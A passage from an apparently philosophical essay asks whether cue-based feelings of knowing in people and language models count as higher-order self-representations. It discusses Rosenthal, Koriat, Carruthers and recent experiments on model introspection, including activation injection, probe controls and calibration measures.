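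Cacioli's targets count right answers, which requires an answer key, rather than measuring agreement, although Cacioli describes the method as distilling self-consistency. If the model wrongly answered "Sydney" all ten times, a target based on agreement would be 95 per cent, whereas Cacioli's would be 5. The AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for ten-sample self-consistency also depends on an answer key. It means that the number of right answers in ten attempts almost perfectly predicts whether another attempt will be right.

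The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to state something about its chance of being right, but not that it can learn to report agreement among its sampled answers. A direct test would train the model on semantic entropy instead of an answer key, then ask it deceptive questions. If it reported agreement, it would express high confidence in the wrong answers it repeats, as Koriat's participants did with popular wrong answers.

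## Does inferring from cues disqualify a judgment from being higher-order?

A higher-order representation is a state whose content is about another of the system's own mental or computational states. "Bellini composed *Norma*" is about an opera. "I know who composed *Norma*" is about the speaker's own memory, so it seems to be a higher-order judgment. But if people and models infer such judgments from cues, someone might object that they aren't representing their own memory at all. The objection runs as follows:

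1. Higher-order awareness of a mental state must be immediate, not a conclusion that someone infers.
2. People and models infer cue-based judgments.
3. Therefore, cue-based judgments are not higher-order awareness.

In general, how someone reaches a judgment doesn't settle what it is about. A doctor who infers from a blood test that a patient has an infection is making a judgment about the infection. That judgment is true if the patient is infected and false if not, whatever the test showed. Similarly, someone who infers from the letter B that they know a composer's name is making a judgment about their memory. Anyone defending the immediacy premise therefore needs a special reason to treat judgments about one's own mind differently.

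### Must higher-order awareness be immediate?

That reason comes from theories of consciousness. In *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Rosenthal (2026) says that all higher-order theories start from the commonsense idea that people are always aware, somehow, of their conscious mental states. In his own version, this awareness is a thought. Someone consciously sees a cup when they also have a thought that they are seeing it. That thought is rarely conscious itself, because to be conscious it would need a further thought about it.

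But not every thought about one's own state makes that state conscious. Suppose a woman notices that she has slammed three doors and concludes that she must be angry. She has a thought about her anger, but she knows about it only as an observer would, and the anger may still not be conscious. Requiring the thought to be immediate excludes such cases.

Descriptions of Rosenthal's requirement differ in strictness. Calabi (2016) describes the higher-order thought as arising without intermediaries such as images, feelings or other judgments. A feeling of knowing based on fragments of a name would not meet this requirement. Balog (2000), in *Comments on David Rosenthal's "Consciousness, Content, and Metacognitive Judgments"*, gives a weaker version, in which the thinker must not think that the higher-order thought came from conscious inference, so the thought only has to seem non-inferential.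 Someone who suddenly feels sure they know a name would meet this weaker requirement, even if an unconscious inference produced the feeling.

Even the strict version doesn't rule out cue-based judgments as higher-order representations, because it concerns which thoughts make a state conscious. The woman's conclusion fails the test but is still about her anger. At most, the argument shows that a feeling of knowing doesn't make the stored answer conscious, which is already obvious because the person can't recall it.

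### Unconscious inference and conscious feelings

The premise that people infer cue-based judgments covers both deliberate reasoning, as when a student decides that she revised a topic last week and so ought to know the answer, and feelings that people can't explain. Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, argues that these feelings come from inference too, but that the inference is unconscious:

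1. A question sets off unconscious processes, such as registering how familiar it is and how easily fragments of an answer come to mind.
2. These processes produce a conscious feeling of knowing.
3. The person uses the feeling to decide what to do, such as whether to spend more time on an exam question.

Koriat thinks the feeling gives people some control over influences that would otherwise affect their behaviour automatically. Someone who realises that a feeling has a misleading source can choose to ignore it.

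Only deliberate inference conflicts with the weaker version of Rosenthal's requirement. The student knows that she reasoned her way to her judgment, whereas a person with a name on the tip of the tongue feels as if they sense the name directly. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2000), in *Conscious and Unconscious Metacognition*, point out that this experience would be the same whether a monitor or an unconscious heuristic produced it, so we can't use it to decide between them.

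They also compare these judgments to perception. A theory dating back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century holds that people see depth by unconsciously inferring it from cues. If that is right, someone who sees that a cup is closer than a plate has inferred it, but their perception is still about the cup and the plate. Similarly, inference from cues would be an odd reason to deny that a judgment is about memory.

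### Rosenthal's exchange with metacognition researchers

Koriat and Levy-Sadot's paper appeared in a journal issue edited by the psychologist Thomas Nelson and the philosopher Georges Rey. Rosenthal's paper in the same issue, which Balog summarises, discusses a problem that feelings of knowing pose for his theory. If a suitable thought about a state makes that state conscious, then thinking "I know the capital of Hungary" might be expected to make one's knowledge that it is Budapest conscious. But people can make this judgment when "Budapest" hasn't come to mind.

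Rosenthal replied that the judgment leaves out part of the memory's content. Suppose someone can't quite recall who wrote *Out of Africa*. They are aware of having a state that specifies the author, but they aren't aware of its full content, which is that the author is Karen Blixen. On Rosenthal's theory, a state is conscious only if the higher-order thought represents its full content.

A feeling of knowing, then, fails to make the answer conscious because it doesn't include the answer, not because it is inferred from cues. A monitor like Hart's would have the same limitation, since it could detect directly that an answer was stored without making "Karen Blixen" conscious.

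Rosenthal's reply also suggests how a judgment can be about a memory that the person hasn't detected. People can refer to something by describing it, as when they talk about the tallest person in Peru without knowing who that is. In the same way, they can refer to a memory as "the memory that tells me who wrote this book". If they have no such memory, the judgment is false, but it is still about what they remember.

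He even accepted Nelson and Narens's "No-Magic" hypothesis, that feelings of knowing come from applying rules to whatever people can consciously remember about the missing item, not from monitoring unconscious information. Balog takes this to mean that the stored knowledge has no direct causal connection to the judgment. It could still have an indirect one, as in Koriat's chain S → P → J, whenever the fragments that come to mind are from the stored answer.

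Balog disputes Rosenthal's further claim that feelings of knowing support his theory over "inner sense" theories, in which people become conscious of their mental states by something like perception. A supporter of inner sense can agree that feelings of knowing involve thoughts about one's own states and still hold that consciousness requires something else. But Balog accepts that these judgments are "higher order thoughts on anybody's account", and neither philosopher treats the lack of direct access as a reason to deny that they are higher-order.

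*Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False* has since raised the same problem as an objection. It argues that metacognition experiments show that people can be aware of a mental state without that state becoming conscious. This would refute the principle that a state is conscious if and only if one is aware of it. However, Rosenthal's 2026 account presents awareness as a necessary condition for consciousness, which such cases don't contradict.

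Rosenthal also writes there that higher-order awareness is "plainly different from metacognition". He argues that people can be aware of a state without being able to assess it, and can monitor states they are unaware of. For example, a solution may come to someone who has stopped thinking about a problem, which suggests that they were unconsciously checking possible steps. Again, neither reason depends on whether the judgment is inferred.

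### Self-knowledge as interpretation

The philosopher Peter Carruthers would reject the immediacy premise. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind* for the view that people learn about their own mental states through the same kind of inference they use to understand others.

Suppose a friend trying to recall a name hesitates, says "It begins with B" and turns down help. An observer infers that she knows the name. On Carruthers's view, she reaches the same conclusion about herself by a similar process, although she may have evidence the observer lacks, such as letters she hasn't mentioned. If he is right, a rule that higher-order judgments can't be inferred would exclude much of ordinary self-knowledge as well as feelings of knowing.

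### "I know this" or "this question is easy"?

A stronger objection concerns what the judgment is about and doesn't require higher-order judgments to be immediate. Suppose someone asks a model whether it can answer a question, and the model says "yes", but its reply depends only on how famous the question's subject is. The reply may then mean only "this question is easy", even though it is phrased as a claim about the model.

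Koriat and Levy-Sadot raise a similar doubt about unconscious monitoring in people. They discuss an experiment in which students walked more slowly down a corridor after seeing words associated with old age. Later researchers failed to replicate this result, but the conceptual point doesn't depend on it. Koriat and Levy-Sadot see no need to suppose that the words gave the students a new belief. Similarly, a familiar arithmetic problem might lead someone to try retrieving the answer without giving them an unconscious belief that they know it. Koriat and Levy-Sadot regard the existence of such beliefs as an open question for experiments.

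The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) defends the related view that people and animals can monitor their progress towards informational goals "without representing their own mental states as mental states". She calls this procedural metacognition. A monkey might skip a difficult trial because it feels uncertain, without having any thought about its uncertainty.

Singh and colleagues describe a comparable hypothetical case in a model. Altering the model's activations makes a hidden state unusually large, and a feature that responds to large hidden states makes the model output "my activations were altered". The report would be reliable, but the feature might be only a link in a causal chain. They compare the feature to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation of temperature explains little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

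Direct access wouldn't answer this objection. If Hart's monitor only started a search whenever an answer was stored, it might be just a switch. A signal isn't about a memory merely because the memory directly caused it, and inferring the signal from cues doesn't prevent it from being about the memory.

### Testing what a judgment is about

Three possible meanings of a "yes" come apart when different things change:

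| Change | "This question is easy for most people" | "This question is familiar to me" | "I know the answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system learns the answer without seeing the question more often | No change | No change | Becomes true |
| The system sees the question often but never the answer | No change | Becomes true | No change |
| Most people learn the answer | Becomes true | No change | No change |

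An experimenter can therefore change the memory while keeping the question the same. If the judgment changes with the memory, it is unlikely to be only about how easy the question is. Fu and colleagues did this by changing models' weights, and the judgments often didn't reflect what the models had learned. This doesn't settle whether the judgments were about the models' knowledge or about something else. A person who judges their own knowledge by familiarity can also fail to notice that they have learned something. Their judgment would still be about their knowledge, but it would be mistaken.

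It matters whether the judgment can misrepresent the system's own state. People who had practised 25 + 39 acted as if they knew the answer to 25 × 39. Their judgment was true if it meant "this looks familiar" but false if it meant "I know this". We can't choose between these descriptions from the cue alone. But people were deciding whether to retrieve an answer, and familiarity was useful only as a sign that retrieval would work.

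A model's training may give some reason to treat a "yes" before a wrong answer as an error about what the model knows. Park and colleagues' method rewarded a "yes" only when the model's own answer was right. But as Singh and colleagues note, philosophers disagree about whether a state's content depends on the information it carries, its function, its structure or how the system uses it.

Koriat's observation that people sometimes discount a misleading feeling suggests another way to separate a judgment's content from its cue. If people are told that a question seems familiar only because it appeared in an earlier list, they should be less inclined to say "I know this" but no less inclined to say "this is familiar". Researchers could test this in a model by repeatedly showing it some questions without answers, then telling it about the repetition. They would need to give the same warning about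 questions they hadn't repeated, because any warning might make the model more cautious.

Researchers can also ask **whether the judgment differs from one about another system**. Suppose a model gives these probabilities that it, and another model, will answer correctly:

| Question | Itself | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 10 |

The model's judgments about itself and about the other model always differ by 20 points, so it could be estimating each question's difficulty and adding 20 points for itself. Better evidence would be a difference that varied from question to question and matched what each model knew. For example, researchers could teach one model facts about an invented town and see whether its judgments rose for itself but not for the other model.

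Singh and colleagues suggest further evidence. A signal that represents abnormal processing should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it in other tasks, such as deciding how cautiously to answer. Similarly, a signal that means "I know this" should work across topics and influence whether the model answers, hedges or looks something up. The signal should also be separable from its usual cue, for example with questions the model can't answer about familiar subjects.

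### Could a model's report come from the input alone?

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first, privileged access, requires that a report depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for. The second, "second-order computation", requires that the report come from a state that represents something about the model's task-related representations. This second condition concerns what the state represents, whereas Fleming and Daw's second-order models require only a partly separate signal.

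The second condition matters because models use their hidden states for every task. A model that classifies a film review as negative relies on them, but nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects.

Singh and colleagues first re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which Llama 3.1 8B read sentences describing ethical or unethical actions. Ji-An's team used the model's hidden states to sort the sentences into two groups. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model succeeded, which seemed to show that it could monitor its own activations.

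However, a model could succeed simply by detecting that one group contained more unethical actions. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the ethical labels before training the probe that sorted the hidden states. The resulting groups still depended on the model's activations but no longer matched the ethical distinction. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the larger group.

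In another version, the groups came from the main direction in which the hidden states varied, without ethical labels. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer processes them. These input-only probes predicted the groups at least as well as the model did.

They found the same thing in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which gave models false statements that contradicted facts they had stored. The researchers measured how strongly the models' hidden states favoured the stored answer and the false one, divided each measure into three levels, and asked the models to predict the level. Singh and colleagues' probes received only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". These were the proportions of correct predictions, using the better of two probes:

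| Model and measure | Model | Input-only probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, stored answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, stored answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The comparison isn't quite equal, because the models were given 30 examples and the probes up to 450. The probes also show only that the input contains enough information for the task, not that the models relied on it. And the model's failure with shuffled labels might mean only that it couldn't learn an arbitrary distinction from a few examples. But the results support Singh and colleagues' main conclusion that success on the original tasks didn't require privileged access. Seo and colleagues' question-only control supports the same conclusion about predicting a model's errors.

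### Can models tell that someone has altered their activations?

Another experiment meets the privileged-access condition by design. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their minds. In some trials, he added a vector for a concept to the model's activations. Nothing in the text indicated which trials these were, but the models could sometimes tell that he had added one.

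Singh and colleagues object that the models might have detected only that something was unusual, which was the case in exactly the trials where Lindsey had altered the activations. They therefore added trials where they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B broadly reproduced Lindsey's result when they had to choose between an injected thought and no intervention, but they also often reported an injected thought after the obsession prompt. When Singh and colleagues added "manipulation through the text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and still favoured "injected thought", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed with three options.

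So these models' reports don't specifically track direct changes to their activations. They might still reflect some kind of self-monitoring, because the obsession prompt also changes a model's hidden states. A monitor that registered "I'm preoccupied with sushi" could be right in both cases without identifying the cause. Singh and colleagues accept this, and add that passing the test wouldn't have proved self-monitoring either, since a model could learn to recognise the typical effects of each intervention. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

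### An advantage over outsiders

Singh and colleagues describe a different standard, set by Song and colleagues (2025). Under this standard, a system shows introspection only if it reports its own state more reliably than a third party could by any process that uses the same amount of computation or less.

Suppose a model's claims to know answers have an AUROC of 0.75, and a small classifier that reads only the questions scores 0.70. If another process available to an outsider scores 0.78 with the same amount of computation, the model fails Song and colleagues' test. It might still have privileged access in Singh and colleagues' sense, because its advantage over the classifier could come from information that isn't in the question, even if it doesn't use that information very well.

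The result also depends on what the third party is allowed to do. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people. One person might care a lot about a flat's ceiling height and little about its size. The researchers set the importance of each feature at random and never stated it in the training examples. When they asked the models how much weight they gave each feature, the replies correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that influenced their choices. Replies from the untrained models were unrelated to these weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01).

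An outsider couldn't have guessed the weights from the question alone, but could have estimated them by watching the models make many choices, as the researchers did. Song and colleagues allow the third party to do this.

Plunkett and colleagues also recognise that training may have given the models a stored fact about their preferences, which the models retrieved when asked. In that case, the reports would be about the models themselves but wouldn't involve monitoring how they choose. Similarly, someone can believe "I'm good at geography" without checking their memory for a particular capital.

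Judgments based on cues can pass Song and colleagues' test if the cues are private, such as the letters that come to a person's mind. But in Koriat's letter-string experiments, people had no clear advantage over an observer who knew how many letters they had recalled. Song and colleagues' test measures how useful a self-report is compared with the alternatives, not whether the system inferred it or what it represents.

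### Would a ban on cues exclude people too?

If using cues disqualifies a model's judgment from being higher-order, it should also disqualify a person's judgment that rests on the same kind of cues. The experiments on familiarity and partial recall suggest that human feelings of knowing do rest on such cues. Someone who says "I know her name, but I can't think of it" would then not be representing their own memory. That is hard to accept, because such remarks are among the clearest examples of people thinking about what they know.

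A supporter of procedural metacognition could accept this result and say that human feelings of knowing guide memory searches without representing memory. This is plausible for the choices people made within a second in Reder's arithmetic task, but less plausible once someone puts the feeling into words. People can also use the idea of knowing to explain why a friend gave the wrong answer, or to admit that they were wrong to think they knew something. When they use the same idea to describe their feeling, their judgment is about their own knowledge, even if the feeling that prompted it was not.

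This reply also shows why a model saying "I know" isn't enough to establish that its judgment is higher-order, since a simple detector could produce the same words. We would need evidence that the model uses the judgment in a similarly flexible way, for instance by withdrawing it when it learns that a cue was misleading.

Another reply is that people's inferences produce a conscious feeling, while a model's may not. Koriat and Levy-Sadot hold that feelings are conscious states, even when their causes are unconscious. Such a feeling could be an important difference between people and models, but it doesn't determine what a judgment is about. Koriat and Levy-Sadot also see no reason in principle why knowledge about one's own knowledge couldn't be unconscious, and in Rosenthal's theory most higher-order thoughts are unconscious.

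A critic could instead distinguish between kinds of cue. Koriat emphasises that the cues behind feelings of knowing come from a person's own processing, such as how easily fragments come to mind. Such cues are facts about that person, unlike the number of people who know the capital of Hungary. On this view, a model whose judgment depends on how readily it can produce an answer has a better claim to self-knowledge than one that has learned which topics are easy. But even a cue about the system's own processing can lead to a judgment about something else. Someone who recalls an answer easily might conclude "I know this" or "this is an easy question", and we can tell which judgment they made only from how they use it.
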